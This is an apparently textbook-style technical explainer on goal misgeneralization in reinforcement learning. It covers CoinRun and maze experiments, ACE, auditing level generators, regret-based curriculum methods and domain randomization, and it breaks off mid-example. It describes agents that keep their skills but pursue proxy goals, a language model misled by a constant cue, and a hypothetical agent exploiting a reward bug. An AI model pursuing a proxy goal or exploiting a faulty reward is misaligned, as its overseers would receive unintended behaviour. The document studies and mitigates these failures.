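Training on more levels can make goal misgeneralization more likely, because an agent must have skills that carry over to new levels before it can use them for the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues list two preconditions for this failure, a sufficiently diverse training environment and a proxy that matches the intended goal in training but diverges from it later.

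Varying the coin's position worked at surprisingly low doses. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often, and higher shares helped more. Two percent of 100,000 levels is 2,000 levels, and in some of these the coin would still be on the agent's path. (How far below 2% a designer can go depends partly on the training method, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues found regret-based methods more robust than fixed-distribution training.)

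Shah and colleagues instead moved the coin a small distance in many levels. Agents trained with the coin in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in it. The coin's position varied in steps of 10% of the level's length, so it was at 80%, 90% or 100% with equal probability. The coin was therefore away from the end in two-thirds of the training levels, which is more variation than "the rightmost 20%" suggests.

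The maze needed wider variation, because the mouse kept relying on location until the region where the cheese could appear, which ranged in size from 1 to 16, was quite large.

The amount of reward an agent loses by pursuing the wrong goal may explain part of this difference. If the cheese is five steps from the corner, a mouse can run to the corner first and then fetch the cheese. The detour might add as many as ten steps, which would reduce the reward by about 1% with the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used. A CoinRun agent that jumps over the coin and stays pressed against the wall gets no reward. A designer who widens a range should therefore check how much return an agent loses by pursuing the proxy goal on the new levels, as well as how many new levels there are.

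The timing of the designer's change also matters. In their 2026 maze experiments, Brown and Young trained 96 of the 108 agents in two stages of 3 million steps each, sometimes with a different goal object in the second. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal didn't have. If the two goals shared a feature, such as the color red, the agents developed a much weaker preference for the second goal's new feature than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences significantly.

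Although these experiments involved colors and shapes rather than positions, they suggest that repairing a generator halfway through training could be less effective than repairing it at the start, because the old cue may keep the agent from learning the new one. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, using a few numbers per agent. They report a good fit, including on types of training history that were not used to fit the model. Such a model could help designers decide which cues to test first, if it also works outside small mazes.

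### Learning from levels without rewards

All these remedies require the designer to change the training levels. ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), from the company Aligned AI, instead uses levels where the coin has already moved but the agent receives no reward. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, describe how it works:

1. The agent trains on ordinary levels with the coin at the end.
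2. It explores 50 levels with randomly placed coins, mostly moving right, and saves the images from the first 50 steps of each.
3. The algorithm compares these images with rewarded and unrewarded images from training, and produces two candidate reward functions. In this case, one rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other rewarded reaching the coin.
4. A person looks at a high-scoring image for each candidate and picks the right one.
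5. The agent trains for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, with the chosen function supplying the reward.

The researchers then tested four players on 50,000 new levels with randomly placed coins:

| Player | Coin collected |
|---|---|
| Script that always moves right, sometimes jumping | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE without the human choice, maximizing the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
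| ACE with the human choice | 71.70% |

With 50,000 levels per player, these gaps are too large to be due to chance in which levels were tested. Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as a more than fourfold improvement over the standard agent, but that figure compares the two agents' margins over the script (16.2 points against 3.63). Measured in levels, the improvement was from 59% to 72%. They also show one case where the ACE agent turned back for a coin that the standard agent had left behind, which is better evidence of a changed goal than the average.

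The paper's title includes the phrase "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", which overstates the result, because the ACE agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The paper gives no comparable score for an agent trained on moved coins with the true reward, so it's unclear how many of these misses came from lack of skill. It also reports only one success rate per player, without the variation between training runs. The results come from the algorithm's developers, and because the algorithm is proprietary, outsiders can't repeat the experiment from the paper alone.

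ACE also needs levels in which the cue no longer predicts the goal. A designer who has such levels and can score them correctly would do better to add them to the training set. The method is more useful where new situations are easy to record but hard to score, such as in video from a robot's first days in a new building.

### Auditing a generator with 1,000 levels

A designer can look for false cues before training and test for them afterwards. The audit below uses a generator like CoinRun's, and its counts are made up for illustration.

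A list of the level generator's variables should include everything the code draws at random: difficulty, the number of sections, their length and height, crates, obstacles and background. It should also include everything the code keeps constant, such as the starting point, the coin's position, the number of coins, the end wall and the time limit. The constants are easy to forget because they don't appear in any random draw.

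*Measure how well each variable predicts reward.* An ordinary correlation would miss the worst cases. The distance from the coin to the right-hand end is zero in all 1,000 levels, and a variable that never changes doesn't correlate with anything. Difficulty does correlate with reward, because agents die more often on hard levels, but it isn't something an agent can head for. It is more useful to turn each property into a simple rule, $f$, for where to go, and estimate

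$$h(f) = P_{\theta \sim \Lambda}\big(\text{the coin is where rule } f \text{ leads on level } \theta\big)$$

by counting levels:

| Rule | Levels where it leads to the coin |
|---|---|
| Go to the right-hand end | 1,000 |
| Go to the end wall | 1,000 |
| Go to the highest platform | 210 |
| Go to the last crate | 30 |

The first two rules are perfect substitutes for "go to the coin". A sample of 1,000 levels can't prove that there are no exceptions. If the coin were elsewhere in 0.3% of levels, the sample would still have a 5% chance of including none of them. The designer can read the code to find out whether exceptions are rare or impossible.

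A feature that stays the same in every example can mislead even a system that learns only from examples in its prompt. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues in which the computer asked the user for the values of the unknown variables in an arithmetic expression. Every expression had exactly two unknown variables. When they gave Gopher "6 + 2", it responded with a question about what 6 was. The examples were consistent both with asking only for unknown values and with always asking something first.

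To break each tie, the designer edits the 1,000 levels while keeping their existing terrain and enemies. In one set, the designer moves the coin to a random reachable place, which separates it from both proxies. In another, the designer makes the end wall passable and adds ground behind it, which separates the proxies from each other.

*Compare with an agent that can't see the goal.* The trained agent plays each level with a moved coin twice, once with the coin visible and once with it invisible but still collectable. Suppose the results are:

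| | Invisible coin collected | Invisible coin missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible coin collected** | 540 | 50 |
| **Visible coin missed** | 20 | 390 |

The agent collects the coin in 590 of 1,000 levels when the coin is visible and in 560 when it is invisible, so the 59% success rate is weak evidence that the agent has partly learned the goal. Seeing the coin helps in only 50 of the 440 levels where the agent misses the invisible coin. If an agent trained on random coin positions can collect the coin in 950 levels, the possible gain from seeing it is 390 levels, and the audited agent's net gain of 30 is about 8% of that.

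Using the same levels for both runs makes small effects easier to detect. With two separate sets of 1,000 levels, the difference of 30 would have a standard error of about 22, so it could easily be due to chance. With paired levels, only the 70 levels with different outcomes contribute to the difference, and the standard error falls to about 8. Procgen suits this design because its games are deterministic. If the agent's random choices also use the same seed, the two runs are identical until the visible coin comes into view.

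The designer should also sort the 410 misses by how the agent failed. If it reached the end without the coin in 350 of them and died or got stuck in the other 60, most of the problem is the goal it learned. If the numbers were reversed, the problem would mostly be a lack of skill, and better coin placement might not help much.

Other baselines measure slightly different things. The script that Armstrong and colleagues used doesn't avoid enemies, so the standard agent may lead it by 3.63 points because it survives better rather than because it pursues the coin. Testing the same agent with the coin visible and invisible avoids this problem.

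Cobbe and colleagues provide another kind of baseline for Procgen. They trained policies with masked-out observations to find out what score is trivially achievable. On the hard setting, these policies scored 5 out of 10 in CoinRun and 4 out of 10 in the maze game. A high score without observations can be a simple warning sign that the goal is too predictable, but it can also mean that many levels are easy. The original maze game places the cheese randomly, but its mazes can be as small as 3×3, and a mouse can often find the cheese in such a small maze without seeing anything.

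If the audit finds a tie, the designer varies the coin's position in training, adds a check that each level can be solved, which the fixed position had made unnecessary, then retrains the agent and repeats the test. The designer also needs to repeat the invisible-coin runs, because the new agent may explore more of each level and so touch more invisible coins by accident.

### Cues that nobody listed

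The audit only tests rules that someone has written down. The list above omits "get away from where you started", for example. The right-hand end of a CoinRun level is also the point farthest from the start, so an agent that had learned this rule would also run past the coin and through the passable wall. A mirror-image level, with the start on the right and the coin on the left, would distinguish this rule from "go right".

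Whether the gap matters depends on whether the network has memory. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained had none, so they couldn't keep track of where they had started. The agent that Shah and colleagues trained had memory, so it could in principle have learned either rule. An agent may also do badly on a mirrored level simply because it rarely had to run left in training.

Cues that depend on a combination of variables are even harder to find. In the game with keys and chests, neither the number of keys nor the number of chests would look suspicious on its own. Twenty variables form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and a designer can't build a separate set of test levels for each.

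Some cues aren't in the generator's code. Shah and colleagues mention an image classifier for skin cancer that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Another system was more likely to report pneumonia in X-rays from hospitals with sicker patients. A list of medical variables would probably have left out both the ruler and the hospital's equipment. The 25-step episodes in the grid game with the shields were a similar oversight.

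Two tests can reveal an unlisted cue without naming it. The first is to remove the goal entirely and watch where the agent goes. An agent that still heads purposefully for some part of the level is following something other than the goal. (A sensible search for a missing coin can look similar, so the designer has to check whether the agent keeps ending up in the same kind of place.)

The second method is to test the agent on levels from another source, such as the hand-drawn Griddly levels that Bamford and colleagues made in a browser. If the score falls much further than the difficulty of the new levels explains, the agent probably relied on some regularity of the generator that the new levels lack. This works best if someone other than the generator's programmer makes the new levels, because a second generator by the same programmer may well put the coin at the end too.

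## Deciding how often rare levels appear in training

A generator with a false cue may still produce an occasional level that breaks it, such as a maze with the cheese away from the corner. What the agent learns from these levels depends on how often it trains on them. A designer who can recognize them can fix their share, $\alpha$, by hand, and in CoinRun a share of 2% already helped a lot. The alternative is *unsupervised environment design*, in which an algorithm looks for levels where the agent earns much less than it could and trains the agent on them more often. Nobody has to name the cue. (Some robotics systems similarly widen the ranges of their physics parameters automatically.)

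Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the two approaches, first in theory and then in three maze games.

### Training at 1%, deployment at 100%

Let $R$ be the intended goal and $\tilde{R}$ the proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for $\tilde{R}$ is also best for $R$. It is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy $\pi$ that is best for $\tilde{R}$ falls more than $C$ short of the best return under $R$:

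$$V^R(\pi;\theta) < \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - C.$$

If the best route to the cheese earns 0.96 and a mouse that stays in the corner earns nothing, the level is $C$-distinguishing for every $C$ below 0.96. The same is true of a maze whose walls seal off the corner but not the cheese. No mouse can reach the corner, so every policy is optimal for the proxy goal, including one that avoids the cheese. When $C$ is above zero, some levels belong to neither class, because pursuing the proxy goal on them reduces the return, but by no more than $C$.

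The paper then defines a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*. The training distribution has a share $\alpha$ of $C$-distinguishing levels, and the deployment distribution (the levels the agent meets in use) has a larger share $\beta$. All other levels in both distributions are non-distinguishing. The shift is dangerous when $\alpha$ is near 0 and $\beta$ is near 1.

Take $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 1$, and ignore discounting, so that getting the cheese is worth 1 on every level. A mouse that runs to the corner and stays there has an average training return of

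$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0 = 0.99.$$

In deployment it earns nothing.

### Two theorems about near-optimal policies

Real training never finds exactly the best policy, so both theorems consider policies within some error $\varepsilon$ of the best. Theorem 1 concerns average return, with returns scaled between 0 and 1. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return in training is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment. Under the intended goal, that policy falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best deployment return.

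The proof constructs such a policy. On every level, the policy does what is best for the proxy goal, and on distinguishing levels it picks an option that loses more than $C$. It loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the others, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$, which is no more than $\varepsilon$. In deployment it loses more than $C$ on a share $\beta$ of the levels. The theorem shows only that training may return this policy.

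A larger $\alpha$ gives some protection. If a policy's average shortfall over all training levels is at most $\varepsilon$, its average shortfall on the distinguishing ones is at most $\varepsilon/\alpha$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, that bound is 1, which rules out no policy. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the bound is 0.1, which rules out a mouse that ignores the cheese.

Theorem 2 replaces average return with worst-case regret. Write $G^R(\pi;\theta)$ for the regret on a level, and $G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$ for its average over a distribution. The *minimax regret* objective asks for the policy whose regret is smallest when an adversary picks the worst distribution for it. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in deployment, whatever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are:

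$$G^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) \;\le\; \max_{\Lambda} G^R(\pi;\Lambda) \;\le\; \min_{\pi'}\max_{\Lambda} G^R(\pi';\Lambda) + \varepsilon \;=\; \varepsilon.$$

The first step holds because the adversary could have picked the deployment distribution. The second step is the definition of being within $\varepsilon$. The minimum in the last step is zero because the policy observes the whole level, so a single policy can act optimally on every level. If the adversary is also imperfect, the bound loosens in proportion to its error.

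Conversely, a policy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on every distribution is within $\varepsilon$ of minimax regret.

However, the two theorems use the same symbol for very different requirements. An average error of 0.01 is routine in a simple maze, while a worst-case error of 0.01 means that the mouse's error is at most 0.01 in every maze in the space. Theorem 2 doesn't show how to achieve this, which is what the algorithms are for.

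### PAIRED

An adversary that is rewarded when the agent scores badly tends to choose levels that nobody can solve, because the agent scores worst on those. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this reward in the cheese maze, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the levels in the adversary's store for most training distributions, compared with about 18% of the levels that their corner-cheese generator produced. The resulting agents did badly even on ordinary levels. Rewarding the adversary for regret avoids this problem, because an impossible level has a best return of zero and therefore a regret of zero.

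Computing regret requires knowing the best possible return. PAIRED, the method that Dennis and colleagues introduced, estimates it with a second agent, the antagonist. The agent that the designer actually wants to train is called the protagonist. Each round goes as follows:

1. An adversary network builds a maze by placing the agent, then the goal, then the obstacles one at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the maze several times.
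3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist receive this difference as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

If faster solutions earn more reward, the adversary gets the highest regret from the easiest level that only the antagonist can solve. With a discount factor of 0.99, a five-move level that the protagonist fails has a regret of about 0.96, and a thirty-move level about 0.75. As the protagonist masters the short levels, the adversary has to build harder ones. In a hand-designed labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, while agents trained on randomly placed obstacles never reached it.

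Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy if no player can gain by changing its own policy alone (a Nash equilibrium) and the antagonist and adversary cannot gain by changing theirs together. The second condition matters for false cues. If both agents have learned to run to the corner, both miss the cheese when it is elsewhere. The difference between their returns is then zero, so the adversary gets no reward for building such mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test PAIRED, so it is not known how often this happens.

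PAIRED is also hard to train. Its adversary learns by gradual updates, so it lags behind the agents. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found that in car racing, the adversary often settled on simple tracks that happened to favor the antagonist.

### Replaying and editing levels

Prioritized level replay drops the adversary network. An ordinary generator proposes random levels, and the algorithm keeps those with the highest estimated regret in a buffer of fixed size. In the "robust" version by Jiang and colleagues, each round starts with a weighted coin toss:

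- On one outcome, the generator makes a new level. The agent plays it without learning from it, and the algorithm estimates its regret and stores it if the estimate is high enough.
- On the other outcome, the algorithm draws a level from the buffer. The agent plays it, learns from it, and the algorithm updates the estimate.

Discarding the experience from new levels gives a stronger guarantee than the earlier version, which learned from them. If a fraction $p$ of training comes from the buffer and returns lie between 0 and 1, then at equilibrium the agent's worst-case regret is within $2(1-p)$ of the minimum. With $p = 0.5$ the bound is 1, which every policy satisfies. Training only on the buffer removes the gap in theory, if the regret values are exact.

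The buffer's estimates go out of date as the agent improves. The replay rule in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) therefore mixes two probabilities:

$$P_i = (1-\rho)\,\frac{h(S_i)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j h(S_j)^{1/\tau}} + \rho\,\frac{c - C_i}{\sum_j (c - C_j)}.$$

$S_i$ is the estimated regret of level $i$, and $h$ turns it into a weight based on its rank. $c$ is the current episode number and $C_i$ is the episode in which $S_i$ was last estimated, so the second term gives more weight to levels that the agent hasn't played for a while. The temperature $\tau$ determines how much more weight the first term gives to the highest-ranked levels. If $h$ is one divided by the rank, the first term makes the top level twice as likely to be chosen as the next one at $\tau = 1$, and 1,024 times as likely at $\tau = 0.1$.

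Replay can only revisit levels that the generator has already proposed. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which also edits levels. After the agent trains on a level from the buffer, ACCEL makes a few random changes to that level, such as adding or removing a wall. It then has the agent play the edited level without learning, and stores the level if its estimated regret is high. In the paper's maze experiments, ACCEL started from empty rooms, and its agents solved nearly all of a set of unfamiliar test mazes, while agents trained with replay alone solved less than 80%.

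Editing assumes that similar levels have similar regret. For a corner-seeking mouse, this is largely true of edits that move walls. If the mouse misses the cheese in one maze, it will usually miss it in a copy with one wall moved, so editing can turn a single distinguishing level into hundreds. But the edit that first moves the cheese out of the corner can raise regret from 0 to nearly 1.

### Three maze games

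Abdel Sadek and colleagues mixed their two generators so that $\alpha$, the share of distinguishing levels, ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with 0 and 1 as reference points. They compared fixed-distribution training with robust replay and ACCEL on 13×13 mazes. In *cheese in the corner*, the cheese is normally in the corner but can be anywhere in distinguishing levels. In *cheese on a dish*, the cheese normally lies on a dish, but in distinguishing levels the two are apart and touching the dish ends the episode. *Keys and chests* normally has 3 keys and 10 chests, but distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so hoarding keys wastes time.

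The experiments used two estimates of regret. The *max-latest* estimate is the agent's highest return so far on a level minus its current average return on that level. The *oracle-latest* estimate replaces the highest return so far with the true maximum, which a program computes by finding the shortest path to the cheese or, in keys and chests, by checking 21,600 possible orders of collection.

| Game | Share needed by fixed-distribution training | Regret-based training |
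|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | All versions coped with 1%, some with less |
| Cheese on a dish | About 1% | Coped with smaller shares |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | ACCEL with the true maximum coped with every positive share tested; with max-latest it did worse than fixed-distribution training |

Below these shares, agents still did well on non-distinguishing levels and scored high on the proxy goal in distinguishing levels, so they had kept their skills but were using them for the wrong goal.

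ACCEL with the oracle estimate still performed well in all three games when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. Under the paper's settings, the generator would have produced only about 16 distinguishing levels in a full run of cheese in the corner. The rest of what the mouse learned about cheese outside the corner came from replaying those levels and from edited copies of them.

The regret-based runs took about twice as long because the agents also had to play levels they didn't learn from. To see whether fixed-distribution training could catch up if given as much computing time, the researchers extended it from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion in cheese on a dish. When rare levels made up 0.1% of training, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing. With smaller shares, they still did not match the results of most regret-based methods at 200 million steps.

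The thresholds depend on the design of the environment. In cheese on a dish, the researchers used six layers of the mouse's input to mark the dish and only one to mark the cheese, to make the proxy goal more tempting. With a single layer for each, fixed-distribution training was fairly robust even when rare levels made up a small share of training. Differences in the images, the networks' inputs and how much an agent loses by following the cue probably also help explain why CoinRun needed only 2% and the corner maze about 10%.

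When the researchers moved the cheese through 122 positions in one maze, some mice that performed well on average still failed to find it at isolated positions.

A designer who already knows the proxy goal should probably set $\alpha$ to 10% or more. This takes half the computing time of regret-based training and needs no regret estimate. Regret-based training makes the most sense when distinguishing levels exist but nobody knows what they look like.

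### When the regret estimate is wrong

The max-latest estimate depends on the agent having done well on a level at least once, which made it misleading in keys and chests. A mouse can open at most three chests on either kind of level, but distinguishing levels contain only three, so the mouse rarely gets a high score there by luck.

Suppose the mouse hoards keys on a distinguishing level and opens one chest in every attempt. Its highest and average returns are both 1, so the estimated regret is 0, although the true regret is 2 (ignoring discounting). On an ordinary level, it opens two or three chests, 2.5 on average. The estimate there is 0.5, which is correct. The algorithm therefore prioritizes the ordinary level.

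Replay with this estimate failed to raise the share of distinguishing levels in keys and chests. ACCEL did even worse, apparently because its edits filled the buffer with more levels of the wrong kind. The estimate based on the true maximum avoided the problem, but it needs a program that computes the best possible return, which is practical only for small mazes. No such program exists for city traffic, so the strong results with the true maximum suggest how much accurate regret estimates would help, but they are not a reliable forecast for other environments.

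Estimates that use the agent's critic have a different weakness, which is that they can be too low when the critic's prediction is too high. Jiang and colleagues describe two such estimates. *Positive value loss* averages the amounts by which the agent did better than the critic predicted. *MaxMC* subtracts the critic's prediction from the highest return so far on the level. If the critic predicts a reward in the corner, as the CoinRun critic did at the end wall, a mouse that finds the corner empty does worse than predicted. This adds nothing to positive value loss, and the inflated prediction lowers MaxMC. Both estimates can therefore give too low a score to a distinguishing level until the critic's predictions improve, which would happen mainly through training on such levels.

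### Levels that the search can't reach

Theorem 2 covers exactly the levels that the adversary can search. Replay at $\alpha = 0$ never finds a maze with the cheese away from the corner, because the generator never makes one. The main version of ACCEL didn't find one either, because its edits moved walls and the mouse but not the cheese.

The researchers also tried other kinds of edits. ACCEL lost much of its advantage when each edited level was distinguishing only with probability $\alpha$, because most edited copies of a distinguishing level were then ordinary. It prevented misgeneralization even at $\alpha = 0$ when an edit could put the cheese anywhere.

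That last result is less surprising than it sounds, because an edit that moves the cheese at random itself generates distinguishing levels. Still, the person who writes the edit doesn't need to suspect that the corner matters. They only need to make every property of the level editable, including those the generator keeps constant, and use the regret estimates to find which ones matter. In CoinRun, they would have to change the generator, since searching over random seeds will not move the coin.

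A less drastic restriction lets the cheese on distinguishing levels appear only in a small region around the corner. Regret-based methods raised the share of these levels too, and in some cases the mice then found cheese anywhere in the maze. Fixed-distribution training did badly at every region size.

Theorem 2 also assumes that the reward is correct on the rare levels, and regret-based training makes mistakes there more harmful. Suppose a bug in one maze out of 100,000 gives the mouse 1 point for every step it spends next to a certain wall. Under a fixed distribution, the mouse would hardly ever encounter the bug. Under regret-based training, if the mouse once earns 50 points there by accident and usually earns 1, the max-latest estimate is 49, far above that of any maze without the bug. The algorithm would replay the level, and ACCEL would copy it, until the mouse had learned to stand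 by the wall. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods treat the goal as uncertain on rare levels.

### Regret that no policy can avoid

The proof of Theorem 2 needs a policy that sees the whole level. Often the agent sees only part of it, and then even the best policy may have some regret.

Suppose the cheese is behind one of two doors, the mouse has no hint as to which, and the episode ends when it opens either. A mouse that opens the left door with probability $q$ has a regret of $1-q$ if the cheese is on the left and $q$ if it is on the right, so its worst-case regret is at least 0.5. Reducing the regret on any other maze below 0.5 therefore doesn't improve the minimax objective. A mouse could satisfy this objective while ignoring the cheese on half of its attempts at every ordinary maze.

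For partly visible levels, the guarantee in Theorem 2 therefore weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon + g$, where $g$ is the smallest achievable worst-case regret minus the smallest achievable regret on the deployment distribution. If deployment contains only ordinary mazes, $g$ is 0.5 in this example. Abdel Sadek and colleagues regard this as a limitation of the standard objective and point to a remedy in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. Roughly, the agent first minimizes its regret on the worst levels, then minimizes it on the remaining levels without increasing it on the worst ones. This addresses the limitation in principle, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test it against false cues.

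### Choosing levels by learnability

Sampling for Learnability, a 2024 alternative to regret-based methods, generates random levels, measures the agent's success rate $p$ on each, and trains on those with the highest $p(1-p)$. This score is greatest at $p = 0.5$ and zero for levels that the agent always or never solves. The method doesn't require an estimate of the best return, but measuring $p$ accurately takes many attempts per level.

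When Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote their paper, nobody had studied how the method affects goal misgeneralization, but some arithmetic suggests what to expect. The table is for a solvable level where success is worth 1.

| Success rate | True regret | Max-latest estimate | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 after one success | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
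| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |

If the mouse never finds the cheese on a level, neither method prioritizes that level. If it finds the cheese once in a hundred attempts, max-latest ranks the level near the top, while learnability ranks it below one that the mouse already solves 95% of the time. Learnability therefore seems poorly suited to correcting a strongly held proxy goal, though it might work on a mouse that hasn't settled on a goal. It also doesn't solve the problem of the two doors, because the mouse guesses right half of the time, which gives that level the highest possible score even though there is nothing to learn.

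Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, where they added a key and a locked door to a standard maze task. Only a small fraction of random mazes require the key, because most have another route to the goal. They tested the agents on hand-designed mazes that all require the key. Agents trained with learnability-based selection did poorly, and those trained with replay using positive value loss or MaxMC did extremely poorly.

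They propose a different estimate, *maximised negative advantage*, which compares the critic's highest prediction with the reward the agent went on to receive. If the critic's prediction rises to 0.8 when the agent picks up the key, but the agent then runs out of time and gets no reward, that stretch of the episode scores 0.8. A critic can also predict too much reward for an impossible maze, so any level that the agent has never solved scores zero. With this estimate, replay became the best of the older methods on the key mazes.

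The estimate should also suit false cues. It measures the kind of disappointment a mouse has when it expects cheese and finds an empty corner, provided that the mouse has found the cheese on that level at least once. However, Mead and colleagues tested skills rather than goals. Their key mazes are rare and important, like distinguishing levels, but an agent that fails them may just not know how to use a key.

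They also found that replay gets worse as mazes grow. When they trained agents on mazes of 17×17 and 21×21 squares instead of 13×13, every method they compared performed worse on the same test mazes, because random generation was less likely to produce useful levels. Performance fell less with a learned generator that builds each part of the maze only when the agent is about to see it, but training took about four times as long. This method also requires knowing which level settings affect what the agent currently sees, which is easy in a grid and much harder in a 3D game or on a real robot.

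## Choosing randomization ranges for simulation-to-reality training

Many of the physical quantities that affect a real robot's behavior, such as fingertip friction and motor delay, are not known exactly. A simulator needs a value for each, and a policy trained on a single set of values often fails on hardware. Roboticists call the mismatch between simulation and hardware the *reality gap*. Domain randomization addresses it by drawing new values for each episode, and the ranges they are drawn from determine which conditions the policy must handle.

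### What a range specifies

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained networks to locate an object on a table from one camera image. The networks trained only on simulated images, with labels rather than rewards. Every surface got a random color, gradient or checker pattern, and up to 10 other objects lay on the table. Because the target's color was random, a network could recognize the target only by its shape and size. The average error on real images was about 1.5 cm, and a robot using two of these networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

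The height of the table stayed constant because a single image from an uncalibrated camera gives little information about distance. A network could therefore treat the height as known. Suppose the camera is 60 cm above the table and the object is 60 cm away horizontally. If someone raises the table by 5 cm, the line of sight through the object meets the old table surface about 65.5 cm away, so a network that relies on the old height would place the object about 5.5 cm too far away.

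A policy can rely on anything that stays constant in training, such as cheese always being in the same corner of a maze. If a quantity varies independently of everything that determines the reward, the policy gains nothing by using it as a cue to the goal, although it may still need to measure the quantity and adjust to it. But if heavy boxes in a simulator always had their target on the left, varying the weight would teach the policy to use weight as a cue for where to push.

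Removing one kind of variation at a time shows how much each contributes. When Tobin and colleagues included only the target object in training scenes, the error on real images that contained other objects rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Fixing the camera position in training raised the error for an object alone on the table from 1.3 to 2.0 cm. Random image noise made almost no difference. Accuracy fell significantly with fewer than 1,000 textures, so a wide range doesn't help much if training includes only a few samples from it.

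### One behavior for all values, or one for each

An object's position doesn't depend on its color, so the network should give the same answer for every color, which is called *invariance*. Friction does affect the correct action, because a slippery object needs a firmer grip. The ideal policy estimates the friction and adjusts its grip to match, which is called *adaptation*.

A small example shows how much this matters. Let $\xi$ be the grip force that an object needs, where 1 is the default, and let $a$ be the force that the robot applies. The loss at each step is $(a-\xi)^2$, and $\xi$ is uniform on $[1-w, 1+w]$. A robot that always applies the same force has an average loss of

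$$\mathbb{E}\left[(a-\xi)^2\right] = (a-1)^2 + \frac{w^2}{3},$$

where the second term is the variance of $\xi$. The best fixed force is $a=1$, and it still loses $w^2/3$. With $w=0.6$, that is 0.12 per step, or 12 over an episode of 100 steps.

Suppose the first grip reveals $\xi$, for instance through how far the object slips. A policy with memory then loses 0.12 on average in the first step and nothing afterwards, provided $\xi$ stays the same for the whole episode. The policy also only learns to adapt within the training range. If a real object needs a force of 2, a policy that never needed more than 1.6 in training may not apply more than that.

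In this example, a wider range raises the average loss, but the best fixed force stays at 1 because the loss is symmetrical. Suppose instead that the loss per unit of force is nine times as large for gripping too weakly as for gripping too hard. The best fixed force is then the one that suffices for 90% of the draws, which is $1 + 0.8w$, or 1.08 when $w = 0.1$ and 1.48 when $w = 0.6$. If the real object needs a force of 1, the policy from the wider range squeezes 48% too hard, although the reward function is the same for both ranges. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (Tiboni, Klink and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a general trade-off in which too much variation makes policies overly conservative and too little makes them fail outside the training conditions.

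There is good evidence that trained policies adapt. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) describes a policy with memory, trained to control a robot hand. In 10,000 simulated trials, the hand turned the whole cube over repeatedly. Each flip took about 4 seconds once the hand had settled in, and the first took about 1.6 seconds longer. When the researchers wiped the policy's memory partway through, the next flip again took much longer, even though the physics had not changed. They averaged these times only over trials with 50 completed flips. Otherwise, trials with the hardest physics settings would have dropped out of the average early, and even a policy that couldn't adapt would have seemed to improve.

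### Reading a table of ranges

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TRANSIC*, trained a robot arm in simulation to carry out four steps in assembling a small table. These were the physics ranges:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Mass of the robot | 0.5 to 1.5 times the default |
| Friction of the robot | 0.7 to 1.3 times |
| Joint limits, stiffness and damping | 1.00 to 1.01 times |
| Mass of objects | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
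| Friction of objects (ordinary, rolling and torsional) | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Bounciness and compliance of objects | Default plus 0 to 1 |
| Gravity | Default plus 0 to 0.4 |

Under this specification, an object may weigh from 0.5 to 1.5 times its default weight, so a policy that relies on the default will often be using the wrong weight. Joint stiffness varies by at most 1%, so it is effectively constant. Gravity changes in one direction only, by up to about 4% if the unit is meters per second squared.

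The table has no row for object shape or motor delays. The researchers added noise to the robot's sensor readings in a later training stage. In the first assembly step, the robot pushes the tabletop into a corner between two walls. The tabletop starts within 1.5 cm of a fixed point along each axis and within 15 degrees of a fixed angle, and none of the listed variations moves the walls.

"Push the tabletop into the corner" and "push the tabletop to this spot" therefore earn the same reward on every training level. The second is a proxy goal, and varying mass or friction would never distinguish it from the first. This was harmless in the researchers' laboratory because they had glued the walls to the real table in the same position as in simulation, but a policy that learned the proxy might fail if the walls were somewhere else. Randomizing physics mostly tests whether a policy keeps its skills,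 so a designer who also wants to test its goal has to vary the things that define the task, such as the position of the walls.

### Setting ranges by hand and correcting them

Take a robot that pushes boxes across a table. An engineer might set its ranges like this:

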